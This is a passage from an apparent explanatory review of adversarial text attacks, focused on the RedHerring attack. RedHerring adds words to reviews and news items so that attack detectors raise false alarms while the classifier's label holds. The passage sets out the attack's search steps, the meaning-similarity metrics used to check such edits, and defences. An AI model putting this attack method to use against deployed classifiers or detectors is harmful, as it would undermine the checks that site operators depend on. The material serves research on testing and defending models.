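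The printed examples are probably among the better ones, though. RedHerring keeps adding words if the first one doesn't work, so some texts will contain several added words. In the 2023 survey, readers grew more suspicious as attacks replaced more words, and adding words may have the same effect.

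## How programs approximate meaning preservation

An attack program tries far too many versions of a text for people to read them all. TextFooler sent BERT 1,134 queries per long film review, about 215 of which were used only to rank the words. That leaves roughly 900 candidate texts per review, or 900,000 in a test on 1,000 reviews. Morris and colleagues paid six cents for each judgment of whether an edit preserved meaning, and collected ten judgments per text. At that rate, checking all the candidates would have cost about $540,000.

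Programs use a computed similarity score instead. Jin and colleagues write the requirement as

Sim(X, X') ≥ ε,

where Sim is the score and ε is a threshold that the attacker chooses. A program can apply this rule to every candidate during the search, as TextFooler does. RedHerring's search has no such rule, and Rusert calculated similarity scores only for the finished texts.

### Counting edits and shared words

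The simplest score is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Adding one word to a 20-word review gives a distance of 1, or 5% of the review's length. An attacker can limit either the number of edits or the percentage.

Other scores count shared runs of words. For runs of n words, the precision is

Pₙ = (runs in X' that also occur in X) / (all runs in X').

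If an attack adds one new word in the middle of a 20-word review, 20 of the 21 single words still match, so P₁ is 0.95. For neighbouring pairs, P₂ is 18/20, or 0.90, because the new word splits one old pair and creates two new ones. BLEU, the most common score for machine translation, usually combines the results for runs of one to four words.

These scores depend on how much of the wording changed, not on what the change means. "The jokes are not funny" and "the jokes are very funny" are equally close to "the jokes are funny". Faithful rewording scores badly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

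Character edit distance has the same fault. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" is a small edit that changes the meaning, while a version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" is much further from the original but still readable.

### Comparing words by their embeddings

For synonym swaps, a program can check whether the new word means roughly the same as the old one. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings u and v:

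cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity between two word embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. Since ordinary embeddings often place antonyms close together, TextFooler uses a "counter-fitted" set, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. For each word it tries to replace, TextFooler considers up to 50 of the nearest words with a cosine similarity above a threshold. Jin and colleagues give the threshold as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues report it as 0.5.

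Each word has one embedding in this set, whatever sentence it appears in. TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which makes sense only if "ride" means a vehicle. In another review, it changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". "Hardly" and "just" can both mean "barely", but here the swap weakens the complaint or turns it into faint praise. BERT's label went from negative (84% confidence) to positive (99.8%).

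An attack that adds words can't use this check, because an added word has no counterpart in the original. RedHerring could compare the added word "heavily" with the word next to it, "flawed", but their similarity wouldn't show whether the sentence had kept its meaning.

### Checking grammar

TextFooler also requires each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, so a noun replaces a noun. This doesn't always keep the grammar correct. Morris and colleagues ran the altered texts through LanguageTool, a grammar checker, and found more errors than in the originals for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from GeneticAttack, a synonym attack also known as Alzantot. Some are errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" and "they does a ok operating".

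A grammar checker can reject these, but not "the jokes are not funny", which is grammatical. When an attack adds words, grammar checks mainly help make the text less suspicious.

### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a text into one embedding, so a program can compare the original and altered texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. TextFooler uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder for this. On the STS Benchmark, a standard collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, this encoder's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.782. A version of BERT trained for the task reached 0.865.

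Even so, the finished texts could differ a lot from the originals. When TextFooler attacked BERT, its altered news items had an average similarity of 0.57 to the originals, compared with 0.86 for long film reviews. It changed 22% of the words in the news items and 6% in the reviews. Jin and colleagues found that the similarity score was strongly related to the share of words changed across the datasets, so the score partly measures how much the text was edited.

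The description of the check is also inconsistent. In the text, the program compares each candidate with the original, but in the pseudocode it compares the candidate with the current, partly altered version. If the program followed the pseudocode, every step could pass the check while the altered text moved further and further from the original.

### Setting the thresholds by asking people

In 2020, Morris and colleagues tested whether the usual thresholds matched human judgment. They divided the requirements for an altered text into four kinds: keeping the original meaning, staying grammatical, overlapping with the original in its characters, and not making readers suspicious.

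Morris and colleagues then showed people pairs of original and altered texts and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed. They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar" because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

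Next, the researchers looked for thresholds that people would accept. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between a word and its replacement. They then applied that limit while making altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, with a version of BERT as the encoder, and asked people whether the texts kept their meaning. At 0.98, people on average agreed that they did.

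Morris and colleagues built both thresholds and the grammar checker into a stricter version of TextFooler. Its average rating was 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on Rotten Tomatoes. People trying to pick out the altered texts guessed correctly 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. But the stricter version rarely changed BERT's label. The table shows how often each version did, including versions with one of the three limits removed.

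| Dataset | Original TextFooler | Stricter version | Without the word limit | Without the sentence limit | Without the grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The word limit mattered most. Removing it from the stricter version raised the attack's success on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. A very high sentence threshold therefore did little by itself to restrain the attack on long reviews. It restrained the attack more on Rotten Tomatoes, probably because changing one word affects the embedding of a short text more.

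The same tools are therefore poorly suited to checking added words. The word limit, the most effective of the three, doesn't apply to added words. The other two are the sentence score, which is weakest on long texts, and a grammar checker, which made almost no difference.

The fall in success shows that much of TextFooler's reported success came from edits that people didn't accept as preserving meaning. For example, TextFooler changed one review's praise for a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens". The stricter version found "clever traits", but it found no successful edit for most of the ten randomly chosen reviews that Morris and colleagues print. The fall doesn't show that BERT was safe in 2020, because the stricter limits were designed for synonym swaps and would also reject many faithful paraphrases.

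### Negation in newer embeddings

Sentence encoders have improved a great deal since 2020, but many still give a sentence and its negation a high similarity score. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested general-purpose embedding models that did well on a leading benchmark. One test sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated its similarity to a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96 out of 1. On this example, eight of the nine models scored the original as closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. The gte-base model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

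Any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the negation. A threshold of 0.98 would reject both, so a strict threshold can keep out a "not" in a short sentence, but it also rejects good paraphrases.

Cao repeated the comparison on the training part of the STS Benchmark. For pairs that people had rated 0.8 or higher, the models wrongly put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 23% of cases. For pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. Cao suggests that the models prioritize topic and sentence structure, as does the benchmark's rating scale, which runs from "different topics" to "completely equivalent" and does not treat negation separately. An encoder's scores can therefore correlate well with the human ratings even if it handles negation badly.

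*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found the same problem when grading answers with a larger gte model. Among the sentences compared with a reference answer, its negation was the second closest, after the model's conclusion.

The embeddings do contain some information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that match pictures with text, reports that "not" shifts a text's embedding by about 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. However, the similarity score made poor use of that shift when the models compared text with pictures. Cao's remedy, which rests on a similar idea, gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations and leaves the model itself unchanged.

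Other researchers have retrained the encoders. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) trained one on negated sentences, paraphrases and examples of translation errors. On a test of how strongly scores respond to translation errors, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, compared with about 1 for an unrelated sentence. The training made the encoder worse at some other tasks, and its score for finding relevant documents fell from 43 to 36. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses examples written by a large language model to train encoders on both negation and hedges such as "may".

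Hedges and intensifiers are closer to what RedHerring adds. In the same translation test, the sensitivity score of Anschütz and colleagues' encoder for "critical additions" was 0.04 before the negation training and 0.07 after it. The score for a misspelling was 0.03. Training the encoder on "not" therefore did little to make it more sensitive to other harmful additions.

### BERTScore for one added word

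BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence. (Strictly, it compares tokens, which can be pieces of words.) For each word in one text, it finds the most similar word in the other and records their cosine. Three numbers follow:

- **Recall (R):** the average best match for the words of the original, X.
- **Precision (P):** the average best match for the words of the altered text, X'.
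- **F:** 2PR / (P + R), which combines the two and is the figure researchers usually report.

Suppose an attack adds one word to a 20-word text, the 20 original words still match perfectly, and the new word's best match scores 0.5. Recall is 1 because every original word has a perfect match. Precision is (20 + 0.5) / 21 = 0.976, and F is 0.988.

The calculation uses only the new word's best match, not its effect on the sentence. If "not" and "very" both have a best match of 0.5, adding either one to "the jokes are funny" gives the same score, although "not" reverses the meaning and "very" strengthens it.

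The penalty also shrinks as texts grow. If the original has n words and the new word's best match is m, the loss is

1 − F = (1 − m) / (2n + 1 + m).

The table uses m = 0.5 and the average text lengths in Rusert's datasets.

| Length of original | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words (SST-2) | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| 43 words (AG News) | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| 215 words (IMDB) | 0.998 | 0.999 |

A "not" that reverses the verdict of a long review could therefore cost about a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale.

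Real scores don't follow this arithmetic exactly. Adding "not" changes the embeddings of "funny" and nearby words, so the old words no longer match perfectly and recall falls below 1. This drop could help separate "not" from "very", but tests suggest it doesn't help enough. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports that BERTScore and similar measures perform poorly on added negations, antonyms and changed names or numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging edits that BERTScore doesn't penalize. In one case, changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score by 0.28%.

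Word order is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which use the same words but differ in meaning. BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one 68.5% of the time, compared with 52.7% for BLEU and 50% for guessing. On ordinary question pairs, BERTScore did so 76.1% of the time.

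BERTScore can give rare words more weight. A word's weight is −log(p), where p is the share of reference sentences that contain it. If "not" appears in one sentence in ten and "heavily" in one in a thousand, "heavily" counts three times as much. This makes sense for most content words, but it reduces the penalty for a common word, such as "not", that reverses the meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little with translations, and they left it out of most of their tests.

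### Why 0.90 can be a low BERTScore

BERTScore runs from −1 to 1 in theory, but most scores fall in a narrow band near the top. BERTScore's developers write that scores are often between 0.85 and 0.95 with the large version of RoBERTa, the software package's default model for English.

In *Different hug_trans version cause different BertScore*, the GitHub user dzf0023 (2023) asked how "aaaaaa" and "hello there" could score 0.81. Felix Wu, one of the developers, replied that this was reasonable, since two random sentences score about 0.83 with that model. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found a similar pattern in descriptions of computer code, with a median score of 75 for unrelated descriptions and 84 for descriptions of the same code.

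To make the numbers easier to read, the developers offer a rescaled version:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the average score of random pairs. With b = 0.83, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.41 and a score of 0.98 becomes 0.88. On one set of translations from German to English, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.58. Rescaling doesn't change which of two texts scores higher, so it doesn't make BERTScore any better at noticing "not".

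### RedHerring's BERTScores

Rusert uses BERTScore as evidence that RedHerring preserves meaning. The table shows the range of scores across the classifiers he tested, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset (average words per text) | Attack aimed at WDR | Attack aimed at FGWS | Attack aimed at UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (43) | 97.6–97.9 | 90.2–91.4 | 90.1–90.9 |
| IMDB (215) | 96.9–97.1 | 94.6–95.6 | 94.3–95.2 |
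| Rotten Tomatoes (21) | 95.7–96.8 | 93.9–95.6 | 93.5–95.0 |
| SST-2 (20) | 79.8–80.0 | 79.5–80.0 | 79.6–79.9 |

Rusert describes the scores on the first three datasets as a sign of strong similarity. He thinks the SST-2 scores are probably lower because changes affect short texts more. But Rotten Tomatoes reviews are just as short and score about 15 points higher.

The worked example also counts against his explanation. If the original words of a 20-word text matched perfectly and each new word had a best match of 0.5, the attack would have to add 40 words to bring F down to 0.80. Changes in context would lower the number of words needed, but they would do so on Rotten Tomatoes as well.

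The SST-2 scores also vary oddly little, staying within half a point whichever classifier and detector Rusert used. On AG News, the choice of detector changes the score by about seven points. Something other than the added words seems to determine the SST-2 scores.

Rusert's program may have compared the altered SST-2 texts with the wrong originals, for example because one list was in a different order. With the default model and no rescaling, unrelated sentences score about 83, so mismatched pairs could plausibly average 80. If he rescaled the scores, this explanation fails, because random pairs would then score around zero. Another possibility is that he prepared the SST-2 texts differently. In the paper, he doesn't name the model behind the scores or mention rescaling, but he has released his code and examples, so somebody could test the mismatch explanation by matching the pairs and recalculating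 the scores.

The higher scores are also weaker evidence than they look. If they are unrescaled scores from the default model, the 90 to 91 on AG News is only seven or eight points above the score for random sentences. It is also below the average of 93 for the German translations, which people and machines worded independently. Since RedHerring only adds words, scores this low suggest that it often added many. In the simplified model, a score of 90.5 on a 43-word news item corresponds to about 23 added words. Context effects may make the true number much lower, but one-word additions like those in Rusert's printed examples can't be typical of these texts.

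The same score allows even more editing in long reviews. An F of 0.95 corresponds to about five added words in a 20-word text but about 50 in a 215-word one. An average score also can't show whether an individual text has kept its meaning. For example, "somewhat heavily flawed" would probably score well.

### Checking entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model, trained on sentence pairs such as those in MNLI, estimates the probability of this. To check whether an edit preserved meaning, a program can run the model in both directions and require

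min(p(X entails X'), p(X' entails X)) ≥ τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold.

Unlike the similarity scores, this check tests meaning directly, and in principle it catches small changes of strength. If a film's performances are immaculate, they are also generally immaculate, but generally immaculate performances may include a bad one. RedHerring's addition of "generally" therefore fails in one direction. Adding "heavily" to "flawed" fails in the other direction, because something flawed may not be heavily flawed. Adding "any" to "without stickiness" passes in both directions.

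The entailment check depends on the accuracy of the entailment model. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on SNLI, an entailment dataset about picture captions, from 89.4% to 4.0%. Part of that fall came from edits that changed the meaning, since TextFooler's success on SNLI dropped from 94.5% to 7.2% under the stricter limits that Morris and colleagues set. But entailment models can also miss important changes in meaning. In the antonym attacks on MNLI described earlier, BERT kept its answer more than half the time after a word was replaced with its opposite. Length may also be a problem, because the sentences in SNLI and MNLI average about ten words, while IMDB reviews average 215.

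A perfect entailment check would be stricter than a false-alarm attack needs, since readers only have to give the text the same label.

### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model whether two texts mean the same thing. The model can take context into account, and the instructions can specify what counts as a change. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for instance, uses such a judge to compare reworded questions with the originals. Its instructions require each question to entail the other and to have the same correct answer. The reworded question must also leave out nothing important and add nothing irrelevant. By these rules, a judge should reject "generally" and "heavily" and accept "any".

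*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to filter paraphrases, and checked it against human ratings for 1,379 pairs from the STS Benchmark. This is a reasonable test of whether the model recognises broad similarity, but Cao's criticism applies here too. Agreement on a scale based mainly on topic is weak evidence that the model would notice an added "not". *Guarding the Meaning* also lists "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that", although the two sentences have different meanings, even if both turn down a request.

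*perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text without changing its meaning, used Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether 313 pairs of texts matched in meaning. It collected three answers per pair, but at a setting that makes the model give almost the same answer every time, so the repeats add little. Reporting the edit distance alongside the verdicts was more useful, because a judge may approve any two texts that look nearly identical. Its approval is stronger evidence of preserved meaning when the wording has changed substantially. RedHerring's one-word additions are hard to assess this way, because the two texts look nearly identical whether or not the meaning has changed.

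The judge in *perturber* could also be too strict. It tended to label the message as changed when the service added an introductory frame to a text. It did the same when the service rearranged structured data, although there were very few such examples.

Newer and larger models are probably better judges, but a model that is good at other tasks may still overlook a single word. In the 2026 experiments by Yoon, Lim and colleagues, models often repeated their original answer after "not" was added to a question. Those failure rates don't apply directly to judges, because a judge compares two texts side by side, which makes the added word easier to spot than it is when answering a question.

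*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a way to test judges for both kinds of mistake. Some of its edits change the correct verdict, so a reliable judge should change its decision. Others change only the layout, wording or length, so the decision should stay the same. A suitable test for RedHerring would use pairs of texts that differ by one addition, which would be "any" or a stray hyphen in some pairs and "not", "hardly" or "heavily" in others. It would include texts of 20 words and of 200. People would first have to decide which additions change the meaning and which change the label.

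## An attack designed to meet all three conditions, and its results

RedHerring adds words to a text until the detector raises an alarm while the classifier's label is still right. It queries the detector and the classifier as it searches to test the alarm and label conditions, but it never tests the meaning condition.

### How the search works

One of Rusert's examples uses the favourable review in which a label-flipping attack replaced "good" with "unspoiled". RedHerring keeps "good" and adds a word to make "a pretty good film". The classifier still labels the review positive, but the detector reports an attack.

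The program looks for such words in four steps:

1. It deletes each word of the text in turn and ranks the words by how much the deletion lowers the classifier's confidence.
2. It puts a blank next to the top-ranked word and has BERT propose words to fill it. BERT's training consisted largely of filling in blanks, so its suggestions tend to fit the sentence.
3. It tries the suggestions in order of probability and accepts the first one that triggers the detector while the classifier's label holds.
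4. If none of the top suggestions does both, it adds the one that moves the detector's score furthest towards an alarm, then repeats the process at the next word in the ranking.

Rusert gives two reasons for ranking the words by their effect on the classifier, even though the target is the detector. First, most detectors use the classifier's confidence, so a word that matters to the classifier probably matters to the detector too. Second, ranking by the detector's own score would take far more queries. He writes that their number would grow "exponentially", but for WDR it would grow with the square of the text's length. For a 215-word review, the ranking in step 1 takes 216 runs of the classifier. Ranking by WDR's score would take 215 queries to WDR, each requiring another 215 runs, or about 46,000 runs in all.

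The search still takes a lot of computation because step 3 queries the detector for every suggestion. To try ten words at one place in that review, WDR would have to run the classifier about 2,200 times. Rusert set a time limit of one hour on an 80-core machine, which may have ended some searches on long reviews early.

Steps 3 and 4 both choose words by their effect on the detector, to meet the alarm condition. Only step 3 takes the label condition into account, so if a word added at step 4 changes the label, a later addition has to change it back.

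Meaning depends entirely on the decision to add words instead of replacing them, which Rusert made partly to preserve the sense of the text. Most attacks also have explicit safeguards. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, define an adversarial text as one that satisfies

f(X') ≠ f(X) and Cᵢ(X, X') = 1 for every i,

where each Cᵢ is a test that compares the altered text with the original, usually for grammar or similarity of meaning. RedHerring's search contains no such test. It would accept "a hardly good film" if the detector raised an alarm and the classifier still labelled the review positive.

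Such a test is still needed when BERT suggests the words, because its suggestions can change a text's meaning. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel short film reviews altered by BAE, an attack that gets its words from the same kind of model. In one, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". People thought the sentiment had reversed in 60% of the altered reviews that their detector missed and 14% of those it caught. RedHerring should change the meaning less, since it would leave "bright" in the text.

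### How many more alarms the detectors raised

Rusert ran the attack separately against WDR, FGWS and UAPAD, on the same four datasets he used to test the detectors. He altered up to 1,000 texts per dataset (SST-2 has only 872). On every dataset, he paired each detector with ALBERT, RoBERTa and a third classifier, which was BERT for Rotten Tomatoes and DistilBERT for the other three datasets.

He counts every alarm on these texts as an error, so a drop in the detector's accuracy means it flags a larger share of them. The table gives the share flagged before and after the attack, averaged over the three classifiers.

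| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 13.0% → 39.5% | 16.7% → 65.1% | 12.7% → 58.0% |
| IMDB | 13.8% → 34.2% | 10.8% → 82.0% | 23.2% → 43.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 34.0% → 87.5% | 16.1% → 86.2% | 24.9% → 73.9% |
| SST-2 | 37.1% → 91.6% | 25.5% → 85.2% | 32.8% → 74.1% |
| Average | 24.5% → 63.2% | 17.3% → 79.6% | 23.4% → 62.4% |

On average, accuracy fell by 38.7 points for WDR, 62.3 for FGWS and 39.0 for UAPAD. Rusert gives slightly different averages in the text (for example, 61 points for FGWS in the introduction and 60 in the conclusion), but the individual results average to the figures above.

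The attack can work against a detector that rarely flags unaltered text. With RoBERTa on IMDB, FGWS flagged 7.9% of the original reviews, its lowest rate on original text in any test, but 78.4% of the altered ones. WDR held up best with the same classifier and dataset, where it flagged 12.5% of the original reviews and 24.6% of the altered ones.

Rusert concludes that short texts are more vulnerable. An added word changes a short text more, and deleting a word from a short text gives a clearer signal about where to add one. The results for WDR fit this conclusion, and those for UAPAD fit it less closely. The results for FGWS don't fit, because its largest average fall (71.2 points) was on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long as those on Rotten Tomatoes.

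His explanation for FGWS's weakness is also doubtful. FGWS replaces rare words with common ones, and he suggests that RedHerring may add words that FGWS leaves alone because they are common or have no synonyms. That could explain why a detector misses an attack, but here FGWS raises too many alarms. It raises an alarm only when its replacements lower the classifier's confidence, so a word it leaves alone can matter only by changing the effect of replacements elsewhere. The low threshold is a more likely cause. A drop in confidence of just over 0.05 triggers an alarm, and a program that can try many words in many places will often find a change that causes such a drop.

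UAPAD was harder to attack because it outputs only yes or no, with no score to guide the search. Rusert instead used the change in the classifier's confidence when UAPAD applies its perturbation to the text. UAPAD's average fall of 39 points therefore comes from an attack guided by an approximate signal.

### One result worked through

The separate accuracies of the classifier and the detector don't show how often the attack worked, because the same text has to be both classified correctly and flagged. On AG News, the ALBERT classifier labeled 97.6% of the altered items correctly, and the FGWS detector flagged 68.5% of them.

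The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of those figures. It can't be smaller than their sum minus 100%, because at most 2.4% of the items had a wrong label and could account for alarms outside the overlap:

97.6% + 68.5% − 100% = 66.1%.

Between 661 and 685 of the 1,000 items must therefore have met both conditions, and Rusert counts 673. Only 12 of the 685 alarms were on items that the classifier mislabelled, so a reviewer checking them would almost never find a classifier error.

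FGWS had already flagged about 181 of the items before the attack altered them. Even if ALBERT had labelled all 181 correctly, the attack added at least 492 alarms on correctly labelled items. The false positive rate of 50.4% that Rusert lists is again only the increase, from 18.1% to 68.5%.

The number of joint successes varied widely. With WDR as the detector and ALBERT as the classifier, it was 374 of 1,000 on AG News and 899 of 1,000 on Rotten Tomatoes. A text counted as a joint success if the classifier gave it the original's true label and the detector flagged it, even if its meaning had changed.

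The counts for IMDB are unreliable. With RoBERTa and UAPAD, Rusert lists 455 joint successes, but his main results imply at most 348 alarms in a set of 1,000 reviews. The UAPAD counts for the other two classifiers also exceed the possible number of alarms. The FGWS counts would fit a set of roughly 820 to 840 reviews, so the program may not have finished all 1,000 in time. However, a smaller set would make the UAPAD counts even harder to explain.

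### Why the classifiers became more accurate

The classifiers' measured accuracy was higher on the altered texts than on the originals, by an average of 3.0 points when the attack targeted WDR, 7.8 for FGWS and 7.7 for UAPAD.

ALBERT mislabelled 152 of the 1,000 original Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but only 43 after the attack on FGWS. As with DistilBERT's results on short reviews, a search that only kept each earlier label could not have reduced the number of errors.

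Rusert explains that the search rejects words that would make the classifier fail but allows words that raise its confidence in the right label. This accounts for the rise if "fail" means disagreeing with the true label. Under that definition, if the classifier already mislabels a review, the search can accept a word only if it corrects the mistake. An attacker can do the same without a dataset, because people know whether their own review is favourable or their own message is spam.

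The results for WDR on SST-2 seem to contradict this. Each of the three classifiers has exactly the same accuracy after the attack as before, as it would if no labels had changed. DistilBERT's is 55.7%, or about 486 of the 872 reviews. Yet the table of joint successes lists 718 reviews that DistilBERT classified correctly and WDR flagged. Both figures can't be correct. The after-attack accuracies are probably those for the original reviews, entered again by mistake.

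If the count of 718 is right, DistilBERT labelled at least 82.3% of the altered reviews correctly, close to the 84.9% it reached when the attack targeted the other two detectors. The average rise for WDR would then be at least 5.2 points instead of 3.0, and there would no longer be evidence for a rule that freezes earlier labels.

The rise doesn't mean that RedHerring would improve a classifier in ordinary use, because the program uses the true label when choosing its words. Its output therefore consists partly of texts selected because the classifier gets them right. To correct a mislabelled review, an added word probably has to push the text towards its true label, for instance by making muted praise warmer. Readers would still give such a review the same label, but its meaning would differ slightly from what its author wrote.

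### A classifier that generates its answer

Rusert also tried the attack on T5, which he calls a large language model. T5 writes its answer as a word, such as "Positive", instead of choosing from a fixed list. The detectors need confidence scores, so he calculated them from T5's raw scores for only the possible label words. UAPAD couldn't work with this setup, so he tested WDR and FGWS on the two sets of short reviews.

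| Dataset and detector | Alarms before | Alarms after | T5's accuracy before | T5's accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, WDR | 26.7% | 94.6% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, FGWS | 14.7% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| SST-2, WDR | 27.2% | 96.1% | 93.2% | 99.1% |
| SST-2, FGWS | 12.6% | 92.3% | 93.2% | 99.2% |

The test shows that the attack also works when the classifier generates text. He presents it as confirmation that stronger classifiers make the attack easier, but RoBERTa was slightly more accurate than T5 on the original reviews in both datasets, at 88.6% and 94.0%. The attack reduced the detector's accuracy more with T5 than with RoBERTa in two of the four cases and less in the other two.

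### What happens without the label condition

Without the label condition, the only goal of Rusert's attack is to trigger the detector. On Rotten Tomatoes, this version lowered the detectors' accuracy about as much as the full attack did, by 53.3 points for WDR (versus 53.5), 74.2 for FGWS (versus 70.1) and 51.6 for UAPAD (versus 48.9). The classifiers' accuracy, which had risen under the full attack, fell by between 5.1 and 7.4 points on average.

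This version of the attack does not try to flip labels. The classifiers probably got worse because a word that disturbs the detector often does so by disturbing the classifier, which pushes some texts across the decision boundary as a side effect.

A larger share of alarms were justified under the detector-only attack than under the full attack. With RoBERTa and FGWS, the detector-only attack left at least 118 of the 1,000 reviews both mislabelled and flagged, while the full attack left three. At least about one in eight FGWS alarms therefore marked a real mistake under the detector-only attack, compared with about one in 290 under the full attack.

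The table shows how many Rotten Tomatoes reviews met both conditions. Rusert doesn't count joint successes for the detector-only version, so the table gives the largest number that version's separate accuracies allow.

| Classifier | WDR: full attack | WDR: detector only, at most | FGWS: full attack | FGWS: detector only, at most | UAPAD: full attack | UAPAD: detector only, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
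| ALBERT | 899 | 823 | 921 | 809 | 812 | 813 |
| RoBERTa | 837 | 808 | 856 | 784 | 627 | 672 |
| BERT | 810 | 804 | 787 | 772 | 749 | 784 |

The full attack beat even the best possible result for the detector-only version against WDR and FGWS, though the margin was small for BERT. For UAPAD, the figures don't show which version did better.

The AG News results are similar. Classifiers lose accuracy, and the detectors' performance drops about as much as in the full attack. These results are less reliable because three of the six figures for DistilBERT are identical to RoBERTa's and some of the averages don't match the rows above them.

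### Ignoring alarms when the classifier is confident

Rusert proposes a defence, the confidence check, that leaves the classifier and the detector unchanged. The system ignores the detector's alarm if the classifier's confidence in its label is above a threshold C.

The rule relies on the fact that label-flipping attacks usually leave the classifier unsure of its new label, while RedHerring has no need to lower the classifier's confidence. Rusert says that RedHerring avoids lowering it, but the search he describes checks the label, not the confidence. With C at 0.9, the rule would silence the alarms on three of the five reviews he prints, but keep them on the "generally immaculate" and "somewhat heavily flawed" reviews, where ALBERT was less confident.

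He tested the rule on AG News with FGWS and WDR, using RedHerring texts and an equal number of PWWS attacks that had fooled the classifier. At C = 1.0 the rule has no effect. Lowering C removes false alarms but makes the detector miss more real attacks. He found the best balance at about 0.9. At that value, FGWS's average accuracy on the RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The gains for WDR were similar but slightly smaller.

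Suppose a site receives 100 false-alarm texts and 100 label-flipping attacks like these. Without the rule, FGWS flags about 65 of the false-alarm texts and 97 of the attacks, so 60% of its alarms are for texts that misled the classifier. With the rule, it flags about 17 false-alarm texts and 89 attacks, which raises that share to 84% but also increases the number of missed attacks from about 3 to 11. The rule seems worthwhile for a site worried about its reviewers' time, but not if a single missed attack does serious harm.

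The rule might work less well on other datasets, because the threshold of 0.9 comes from a single dataset of news items. Classifier confidence may be lower on short film reviews, where false alarms were most frequent. Rusert's graphs cover only altered texts, so although the rule cannot increase false alarms on unaltered texts, how much it would reduce them is unknown.

In return, the site loses every alarm on texts that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, such as the hostile "tough trash" review, which the classifier labelled positive with about 98% confidence. A site arguably needs a detector most in these cases, since the error can't be spotted from the classifier's confidence.

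Yin and colleagues noticed that detectors did well partly because ordinary attacks leave texts close to the classifier's decision boundary, so they built a test set for detectors from altered texts that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. People rated these texts almost as highly as ordinary attack texts for preserving meaning, giving them 3.90 out of 5 against 3.96 on SST-2 and 4.08 against 4.11 on Yelp restaurant reviews.

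The simplest detector in the comparison flags a text when the classifier's confidence is low. With its threshold set to flag 10% of unaltered texts, it caught 64.0% of ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 but only 31.2% of the high-confidence ones. On AG News, its detection rate fell less, from 95.2% to 82.0%. The detection rate of Yoo and colleagues' detector fell from 62.9% to 31.9% on SST-2.

The high-confidence attacks hardly reduced FGWS's detection rate. It caught 62.9% of the ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2 and 61.8% of the high-confidence ones, and on AG News it did slightly better on the high-confidence attacks. However, its rate against BAE on SST-2 fell from 37.6% to 20.4%. Combining FGWS with the confidence check would therefore discard alarms that FGWS often raises correctly, and would make detection depend on the signal that works worst for these texts.

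### Retraining the detector

Rusert also tried training WDR on RedHerring texts, the usual defense against a known attack. He retrained only WDR's second model on the altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews from the main experiment, then attacked the retrained detector with RedHerring on 500 new reviews.

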